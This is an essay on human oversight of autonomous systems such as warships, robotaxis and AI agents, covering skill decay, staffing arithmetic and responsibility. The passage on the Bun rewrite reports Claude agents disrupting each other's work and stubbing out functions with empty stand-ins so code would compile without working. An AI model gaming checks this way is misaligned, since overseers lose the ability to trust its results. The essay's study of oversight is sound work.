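# Human oversight of autonomous systems by a few experts: accountability and keeping their skills

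## What a few experts are asked to do when systems run themselves

People who oversee an autonomous system watch it run an operation largely by itself, approve or correct its actions, and take over or stop it when it fails. Ships, driverless taxis, nuclear reactors and hospital software increasingly run this way, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The overseers are often few and highly specialised. As the machines improve, these specialists get fewer chances to practise the interventions they are employed to make. Psychologists and engineers have worried about this since at least the early 1980s.

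*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes a warship on which a few people conduct operations and make the key decisions while nearly everything else is automated. Frizell works for BMT, a British maritime design consultancy that has promoted such a ship for 2040 and beyond. According to Naval Technology, BMT calls the concept "lean-crewed" and does not intend to automate the ship completely. The main motive is to keep people out of danger, but some stay aboard because certain decisions are too ethically weighty or too complex to leave to a machine.

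Trouble comes with enemy action, and above all with battle damage. A self-driving car nearing the edge of the area where it can drive itself can warn the driver in good time, or pull over if the driver is not ready. The crew of a damaged warship gets no such pause, and faces a situation much harder to read than a motorway. Frizell and Weir expect at least one of the following, and probably several, to be true of an operator who must step in at short notice:

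- The situation is highly complex, since the automation could not cope with it.
- Events may have overturned earlier assumptions, so that no defined correct response exists.
- The operator may have had no part in the task until that moment, and lacks even basic situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the system now, what it means and what is likely to follow).
- The operator has lost skill through lack of practice and experience.
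- The task may well be the operator's secondary duty.

The list comes from reasoning about a concept ship, not from a count of observed failures, but it does show a trade-off in the design. A system that can act alone only for short spells frees hardly anyone for other work, while one that can act alone nearly all the time frees people but gives them almost no experience on the job. A second layer of automation doesn't necessarily help. If designers add an automatic recovery system so that nobody has to step in at once, and that fails too, the operator arrives later, to worse damage, and knows less than someone who had stepped in at the start. Frizell and Weir call the operator's position in this case the third line of defence.

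In June 2026 the UK government, in *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*, announced a class of ship that will act as a control hub for uncrewed craft without a proportional increase in crew. The plan replaced the Type 83 destroyer. *UK DIP 2026* (Scott, 2026) describes that destroyer as one variant of a possible family of minimally crewed escorts. The overseers will therefore work on one crewed ship and supervise others that may have nobody aboard. BAE Systems, the arms manufacturer, had shown a similar concept at a London arms fair in 2025, in which a command ship with fewer than 100 people would direct four to six missile-carrying vessels, each with a crew of six to twelve, or none. Its staff told the UK Defence Journal that an operator at a console might eventually control another ship's steering, sensors and weapons.

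In October 2026, the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to support a carrier strike group for the first time, as Vincent (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*. *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, from the defence publisher Shephard, draws attention to an obvious weakness, the possible loss of the ship where the controllers sit.

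### Automation, autonomous operation and the overseer

In *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. Frizell and Weir also require that the machine follow a defined process as programmed and need no human intervention under normal operating conditions. They reserve "autonomy" for a machine that uses artificial intelligence to adapt to changes around it, draws on past experience to decide how to behave, and performs a complete task. Cruise control is automation, while an autonomous car would have to do all the driving.

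An autonomous operation is work that a machine carries out and adapts by itself for long periods, within limits people have set. Outside those limits, or when the automation fails, a fallback must do the work or make the situation safe. The fallback is often a person, which designers can overlook if they define the system too narrowly. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which two operators' subtasks are automated and one remaining person monitors both. This appears to remove two jobs, but it also creates a monitoring job to which people are badly suited. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) make the general point that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

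An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an autonomous operation, approve or correct its actions, and take over or stop it if needed. Older writing usually calls this person the operator. An intervention is any act by which an overseer changes what the system does, from offering advice to shutting it down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight can be only part of their job. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its wrong findings is both a user and an overseer.

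### The overseer's four tasks

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor again. Specialists in a control room or on a ship with a small crew have four tasks, which require different abilities: monitoring, diagnosing, authorising, and taking over or stopping the system.

Monitoring means noticing that something is wrong. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who must pick it out from everything else and interpret it correctly. To interpret it, the overseer has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which can be difficult. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of industrial batch processing, where the right value of a variable changes over time, so the overseer needs to know its whole intended course and not just a safe range.

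When something looks wrong, the overseer has to diagnose it, which requires knowing how the system works internally and what its current state is. Modern software makes diagnosis harder. Frizell and Weir point out that a complex system can fail while working exactly as its programmers intended, because an assumption in the design turned out to be false. In that case there is no broken part to find, and the overseer has to use an understanding of the whole system to work out an explanation that won't be in any manual.

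Authorising means approving or refusing a consequential step before the system takes it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this duty to debates over autonomous weapons. They trace a second duty, preventing unintended harm, to aviation. Users of AI agents now have both duties. They argue that to approve a step properly, a person must judge it with expertise in the task, foresee side effects, and keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. An approver also needs enough time to do this and enough standing to refuse. But many users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

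The remaining task is to take over or stop the system. According to Gaube and colleagues, the overseer needs permission to act, the relevant skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone else who shares the job. The intervention also has to be feasible at that moment. Stopping is easiest when the system is safe once stopped. An aircraft cannot safely be switched off in flight, so a pilot or another machine has to stabilise it first.

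A person may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. A useful measure is therefore proficiency, meaning a person's current ability, shown in a test or in real work, to carry out a stated intervention to a stated standard. Headcount is a poor substitute because, as Gan and Gan (2026) observe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the number of people assigned to checking does not establish that they have between them every ability the checking needs.

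*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require, and that such policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and give a false sense of security. The policies cover a wide range of officials and algorithms, so the result does not apply directly to a reactor crew with years of specialised training. But it does mean that an organisation cannot treat the presence of an overseer as evidence that oversight works.

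### Why the experts are highly valued

One reason is the time it takes to train an expert. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, held reactor operators to the highest possible standard of what he called "level of knowledge". Power Magazine describes that knowledge as a form of "people maintenance", because people, like machines, need preventive and sometimes corrective upkeep to perform as expected. It adds that trainees should have the basic skills before they touch any equipment. On this view, employers have to keep paying for expertise.

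Substitutes are also scarce. Wirtz (2026) argues in *The Surface Navy in an AI World* that the people aboard the US Navy's planned frigate will be its unique contribution. Autonomous weapons can arrive from many directions, and uncrewed vessels can exceed a frigate in endurance and carrying capacity, but human judgement on the spot is hard to replace. Wirtz is arguing for a ship design and does not measure how much that judgement is worth. Recruitment is a plainer cause of scarcity. The Royal Navy often misses its recruitment targets, as the UK Defence Journal notes, and this is one reason lean crews are attractive. A shortage of people thus encourages automation, which makes each remaining specialist harder to do without.

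Overseers also need authority, which they cannot simply delegate. Frizell and Weir expect some decisions at sea to stay with people on ethical grounds, however capable the ship becomes. According to Gan and Gan's summary, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the authorised person lacks recent practice, a skilled colleague nearby may not have the authority to step in, and in an emergency there may be no time to bring the two together.

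### Bainbridge's diagnosis

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out why such a job goes wrong in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Strauch (2017), a tribute with the same title, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge set out to explain why this would not work, using examples mostly from process plants, such as chemical works, and from flight decks.

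Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with the tasks left over after automation. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The system still contains the designer's own errors, and the operator must do the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting the person who must do them. They include watching the automatic system and taking over from it.

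Taking over requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a plant's output smoothly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the plant like an inexperienced one. The operator may then cause swings that are hard to distinguish from the effects of the original fault, and correcting them adds to the workload. This happens when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

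Cognitive skills decline too. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that operators taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises would understand and remember little of it. She distinguished this long-term knowledge from "working storage", the operator's running sense of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do so, however well trained.

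Even monitoring is difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners ask the operator to check a computer they installed because it controls the process better than the operator does. No person can verify in real time a decision that a computer makes faster, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

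Bainbridge thought the resulting job was one of the worst kinds, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities it requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of controlling and thinking about the process, while those in a plant that almost never needs them get almost none. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. She was right to say "may", because she drew on a handful of experiments and on general findings about memory and attention. She did not measure how quickly working operators' skills decline or how much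 training would maintain them. Her explanation of why skills decline has nevertheless been influential, and Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the mechanism to AI agents and conclude that oversight degrades the overseer. Bainbridge's operator sat before a quiet control panel, whereas the user of an AI agent may face a constant stream of plans, tool calls and requests for approval. This user is busy approving things and gets little practice at the work itself. John Babick raises the same concern about warships in a July 2026 article on the *Future Tech* page of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC). He writes that a destroyer's second-in-command would want to know whether sailors will trust the AI on board so much that they stop thinking for themselves, and whether losing it in a major battle will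 expose a weakness for which nobody has trained.

### The argument for deliberate practice

None of this matters for a system that never depends on people to rescue it, and Frizell and Weir would prefer more systems of that kind. They think automation should either support an operator who stays in control or run without relying on a person to intervene, even when it fails. But they accept that a lean-crewed ship keeps people aboard because they can adapt to the unexpected, and that this ability depends on experience and proficiency.

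When people remain the fallback, they are usually also accountable, meaning they must explain and answer for an outcome and bear the consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. These arrangements contain a capability gap, because the organisation has made someone responsible who lacks the information, time, authority or skill to fulfil that responsibility. Lack of practice can create this gap, and Frizell and Weir are clear that operators are not at fault when designers set them up to fail in this way.

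The argument that a small group of overseers must have deliberate learning opportunities (time set aside, in live work or in simulation, to perform a task and get feedback on it) runs as follows:

1. When an autonomous operation works well, the interventions left to its overseers are rare and hard.
2. Those interventions need current skill. A qualification earned years earlier is not enough.
3. Skill fades without use.
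4. A small group has little slack. If one member is out of practice, there may be no one else to step in, and time spent practising is time away from the watch.
5. The group is answerable for the outcome all the same.
6. Therefore the organisation that relies on these people must provide practice on purpose, because their ordinary work no longer supplies it.

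## How many systems a few people can oversee

Whoever plans a shift has to set the span of oversight, which is the number of systems or tasks each overseer is responsible for at a time. A narrow span requires more specialists, who are scarce. As the span widens, machines spend more time waiting for help, and this waiting grows much faster than most people expect. A short formula from robotics gives a first estimate of how many systems one person can oversee, but it is an upper limit that real teams fall short of.

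### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. They begin with a robot that has just received an instruction. It works well for a while and then does worse, perhaps because it meets an obstacle. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it going again. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, so the robot takes up this share of one person's attention:

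IT / (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's whole attention:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The extra 1 is the robot that the person is helping while the others run.

Suppose a company has 200 driverless vehicles, and each runs alone for 98 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Each vehicle takes 2% of one person's attention. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one person can oversee, is 98/2 + 1 = 50, so four overseers seem to be enough.

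This holds only if the vehicles are alike, never need help at the same moment, and each need the same amount of help however many there are. Researchers usually state some of these assumptions. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, limit their analysis to identical robots doing independent tasks. Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubted that interaction time stays constant. An operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots rises. They thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

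Software can choose which robot a person attends to next, but a person who doesn't know why it chose that robot may need longer to understand the robot's problem. The software can also choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a security system that shows the guard whichever camera picture has the most movement, so during a windstorm the guard sees pictures of trees.

Neglect time can also vary for the same machine. It shrinks when the surroundings get more complicated or when people distrust the robot and step in early. An engineer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, which raises fan-out without getting any more work done. A company could lengthen neglect time on paper by tolerating worse performance before it counts a vehicle as needing help.

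### Waiting for help, and waiting to be noticed

The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it for people supervising several drones. A drone may wait because the overseer is busy with another one. It may also wait because the overseer has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Both delays lengthen the time the drone spends performing badly, so they go into the denominator with interaction time:

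Fan-out = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one in which unexpected events forced 7 changes of plan and a harder one with 13. Each used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that automatically armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

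Most of the waiting happened because people didn't notice that a drone needed attention. This caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Queuing behind another drone caused much less. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest fall was with the most automated system, which gave people the least to do.

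One display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them. It made things worse because participants became so absorbed in perfecting the future schedule that they missed drones that needed them now. Only three people used each display, and none had operational drone experience, so the exact percentages don't carry over to other work. The more useful result is that failing to notice when a drone needs attention can matter more than queuing, which fits Bainbridge's account of how badly people monitor.

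In the example, if an overseer takes two minutes to notice each stopped vehicle, fan-out falls from 50 to 98/4 + 1, or about 25, and the company needs eight overseers. It can avoid most of this delay if the vehicles alert the overseer, as robotaxis do, but only for problems their software detects.

### The same fleet as a queue

Four overseers are too few for the 200 vehicles, even if each vehicle calls as soon as it needs help. Each vehicle makes one request every 100 minutes, so two requests arrive per minute, and each takes two minutes to handle. This work occupies four overseers on average, a figure engineers call the load. Four people can carry a load of 4 only if every request arrives exactly as one of them becomes free. But requests arrive irregularly, and overseers cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for the next busy one.

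The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the standard way to calculate such waits for telephone exchanges. His formula, now called Erlang C, applies when requests arrive at random and independently of one another, handling times vary randomly around their average, and any free person can take the next request. For a load *a* and *c* overseers, first calculate

B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

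and then add up aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1, calling the total S. The chance that a request has to wait is B / (S + B). The mean wait over all requests is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by (c − a). With a load of 4 and six overseers, B is about 17.1 and S about 42.9, so the chance of waiting is about 28%.

| Overseers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
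|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | all, eventually | grows without limit |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 66 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 17 seconds |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 2 seconds |

Five overseers can keep up, but each is busy 80% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With six overseers, each is busy just under 70% of the time and oversees about 33 vehicles instead of 50.

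Six people have little spare capacity for a surge in requests. If requests rise by half, perhaps because of snow or a faulty software update, the load becomes 6 and the queue in Erlang's model grows without limit. That overstates the queue, because a vehicle that is already waiting can't send another request. When the fixed size of the fleet is included, the queue settles at about nine vehicles, which each wait a little over three minutes, more than ten times the normal wait.

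Vehicles wait longer for help when overseers work in smaller groups. If the company splits its fleet between two control rooms, with 100 vehicles and three overseers in each, the mean wait rises from 17 seconds to 53, even though the staffing and total load are unchanged. This is because an overseer in one room may be idle while vehicles queue for the other. Waits also grow whenever only some members of a team can handle a certain kind of request.

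### Covering the rota

Keeping six overseers on duty around the clock takes at least 26 employees. A week has 168 hours, so each position needs 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and six positions need 25.2. Cover for holidays, illness and training raises the number further.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the rota for remote assistance staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours a week, so covering one seat around the clock takes exactly four people. But Aurora also tells them to leave their workstations during breaks, so someone else has to cover for them then.

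Practice also takes time. If each overseer in the example practises for four hours of a 40-hour week, one seat needs 168/36, or about 4.7 people, and six seats need 28. The company has to employ two more people than it would without practice. A team with a single seat is less able to cover absences. Five people supply 200 hours a week for a seat that needs 168, but when one of them is away the other four supply only 160, and practice is the easiest thing to cancel.

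### Waymo's ratio and what it leaves out

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes nearly 300 employees, by the rota arithmetic.

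Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, but that figure's closeness to the 50 in the example means little because its agents do not watch particular vehicles. A car sends a question, any free agent with the right certification answers it, and the agent returns to a common pool, usually within seconds. Some questions are only about whether a car is clean. Waymo also told Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about their remote staff, that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

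The same ratio could therefore describe a very busy team or a mostly idle one. If each of the 3,000 vehicles asked for help once every 100 minutes, 30 requests would arrive per minute. Those requests would keep 60 of the 70 agents busy if each took two minutes, but only five if each took ten seconds.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,000 vehicles as of October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The February count of 70 agents on duty seems to be the latest that Waymo has published. At the same ratio of agents to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 agents on duty. If Waymo kept 70, requests per vehicle would have to fall by 85% for the agents' workload to stay the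 same.

Waymo expects requests for help per mile to keep falling and says it will adjust staffing to match. Outsiders can see how much its cars drive but not how many requests they send. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, compared with 400,000 for the whole service in February. Cars now drive nearly half the miles without a passenger, so the number of rides is a poor guide to how much driving staff have to support.

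Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often their remote staff step in. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven refused to disclose it. He then urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo replied that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging its driving system, partly because improvements to the system have cut the rate of requests per mile, and partly because so few requests end with an agent's advice. May Mobility, a smaller operator, called the figures confidential and said that they couldn't fairly be compared between companies. The objection to comparison has some merit, because one request may involve far more work than another. Tesla's remote staff may, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles per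 hour, while Aurora's can only give advice. Motional, another of the seven, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but without the total number of requests, these percentages don't show how busy its staff are.

Checking whether 70 agents are enough requires both the request rate and the handling time, though the request rate would not settle whether the cars are safe. Agents also need enough time to answer correctly. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. To judge staffing, a regulator would want the request rate in the busiest hours, the time agents take to answer properly, and the longest waits.

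### When the requests arrive together

Erlang's formula depends on requests arriving independently, which fails when one event affects many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The delayed answers added to existing congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

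*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), covers a later hearing on the disruption. At least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests for help from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company.

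If a power cut makes 50 of the 200 vehicles in the worked example request help within a minute, six overseers can together finish three requests a minute. The last of the 50 vehicles waits about a quarter of an hour, even if no other requests arrive. If ordinary requests continue at two a minute, the backlog shrinks by only one a minute and takes about 50 minutes to clear. The event would barely change an average taken over the whole week.

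Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. An agent who answers requests from one car at a time can't easily see this. Someone has to watch the whole street, which is a different job from answering requests. A car that stops safely without help protects its passengers, but it can still block an ambulance.

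Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment and is now at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

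Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars send to staff. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably cheaper than keeping a large reserve of staff for rare emergencies, but it removes a human check when conditions are unusual, so its success depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

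### When expertise is the limit

So far we have assumed that any free overseer can take any request. This is not quite true at Waymo, where only the most senior agents, the Event Response Team, deal with collisions and the police. If two cars crash while only one of these agents is on duty, the second car has to wait even if every other agent is free. In some work nearly every request needs a particular kind of specialist, so the total number of requests is a poor guide to how many people an employer needs.

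A crew on its way to Mars would be in this position. According to *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, astronauts on the International Space Station can call on more than 80 experts on the ground when they have a technical problem. These experts cover 22 disciplines, have more than 600 years of combined console experience, and see data that the crew often can't. Training encourages astronauts to follow their procedures exactly. Near Mars, a message may take up to 20 minutes each way, so a crew of about four would have to make the first response to an urgent fault alone.

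McTigue and colleagues counted 67 high-priority faults on the International Space Station from 2002 to 2019, of which 18 involved the station's own systems and required urgent diagnosis, or about one a year. One astronaut could easily handle that number of requests, but would be too few for the range of expertise required. Even four people would have to cover 22 disciplines, more than five each, and nobody can predict which one the next fault will involve. They would also need to understand how a repair to one system affects the others, which current crew training does not teach in enough depth.

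McTigue and colleagues want better data systems on board, training that astronauts can use just before they need it, and software that helps them find faults. Writing in about 2021, they did not believe that AI could reproduce the experience of mission control. AI has improved enormously since then, so that judgement has held up less well than the comparison between four people and 80. Even with a very good diagnostic system, the crew would still have to decide whether to act on its answer while Earth was out of reach.

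Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he supervised up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once as they translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. This is an insider's account of a success, since Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it.

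Sumner could not have checked every line himself, because the change added just over a million lines in 11 days, or about 64 a minute around the clock. He had the agents check one another. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks, then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one. Sumner read samples of the code and the agents' output, and when he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it rather than the code itself.

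This worked because Sumner knew what to look for. Before the agents translated anything, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should appear in the new one. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Early on, some agents ran commands that disrupted other agents' work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so the code would have compiled but not done what it was supposed to do. He recognised both problems and rewrote the instructions.

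The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. The team fixed them all. Several came from code that looked almost identical in the two languages but behaved differently. In one case, an instruction ran in the test version but was missing from the version users received. Finding the cause of a fault like that takes someone who knows both languages and the program.

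Sumner was supervising about four groups of 16 agents, but reporting his span as 64 would be misleading. Other agents and a huge set of tests did the routine checking, so the number of agents shows little about how much he had to judge himself. A second engineer would not necessarily have doubled what he could oversee, unless that person also knew Bun well enough to spot a mistake that looked plausible. Sumner knew it that well because he had spent a year writing its first version by hand.

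## Who answers when oversight is shared

Sumner ran the Bun rewrite almost alone, so nobody had to wonder who should explain its faults. Most overseers share their work with colleagues on other shifts, with the engineers who wrote the software, and with the managers who decide how many people to employ. After an accident people ask which of them was responsible, and they may mean any of four things:

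- The duty attached to a role is what a person must do because of the job they hold, such as keeping watch. It applies before anything goes wrong.
- Accountability is having to answer for the outcome afterwards.
- Legal liability is what a court can impose, such as damages or a sentence. It depends on the law and the evidence, and a company can sometimes be liable without having done anything wrong.
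- Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted badly when they could have acted better.

If a competent officer runs a ship aground during the captain's proper hours of sleep, the captain still has to answer for the grounding and the owner may have to pay for it, but it would be unfair to blame the captain. With automation, people can easily conclude that an overseer deserves the blame just because they were on duty.

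### Many hands and unpredictable machines

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought that two responses people often give, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the result, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. An overseer might answer the first question by saying that the harm would have happened anyway, and the second by saying that nobody had mentioned the fault.

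Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle when people act together. Their argument seems right for a control room with four overseers and a good log, where investigators can often establish what each person did. It is harder to trace the contributions of everyone who designed, bought and staffed the system.

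Machines that learn raise a different problem. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of such machines can no longer predict what they will do, so it is unfair to hold those people responsible. He expected society to keep using the machines anyway, which leaves a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as a matter of degree, so that the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is more useful here because overseers usually have some control.

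Some critics deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines. One can also reply that unpredictability is a poor excuse for anyone who chose to use a machine they knew to be unpredictable. A company testing a driverless car doesn't know which pedestrian the car will misjudge, but it knows that the car will misjudge some. This is a good reply to the company, but it has less force against an overseer, who rarely chose the machine.

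The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about the wrong person being blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and the organisation behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to state what would prevent both problems, using the phrase "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account builds on a theory in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. It sets two conditions. The tracking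 condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. A company fails it if the engineers know about a flaw while only the overseer expects to take the blame. But a ship's overseer who understands the ship perfectly and accepts responsibility for it could pass even if she is too out of practice to steer it into harbour.

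### What sharing does inside a small group

Employers add a second overseer because two people should miss fewer errors than one person would. This works poorly if each makes less effort because the other is also checking, a pattern psychologists call social loafing.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared students working alone on a simulated flying task with students in two-person crews. It measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss problems it fails to flag. The crews did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 2001) found that the bias also persisted in professional aircrews. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen reminders to verify the machine's information made a difference.

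Dietlind Cymek and colleagues (2023) measured loafing more directly in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, with a robot as the teammate. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already checked and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five (missing 16%), while people working with the robot found 3.3 (missing 34%).

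Both groups inspected nearly the whole surface of each board, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. A supervisor watching them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Cymek and colleagues suspected that the people paired with the robot looked in the right places but paid less attention to what they saw. The experiment had only five defects and used a robot as the partner, so it is modest evidence about two specialists sharing a watch, but it shows how much sharing could weaken oversight. If two people each independently miss 16% of defects, together they miss less than 3%. If each relaxed as much as the people paired with the robot, together they would miss about 12%, little better than one person working alone.

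It may help to give each overseer something that nobody else checks, or to hide the first person's verdict from the second, much as Sumner did with his AI reviewers.

A handover can also leave no one responsible for a problem, because the person going off watch may think it has passed to the next person, who may not know it exists. Even a careful briefing takes time to absorb, which is why some of Bainbridge's plant operators came in early. A pool like Waymo's avoids the change of shift, but any free agent takes the next question. Two questions from the same car may therefore go to two people, neither of whom has followed its whole journey.

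### One master at a time

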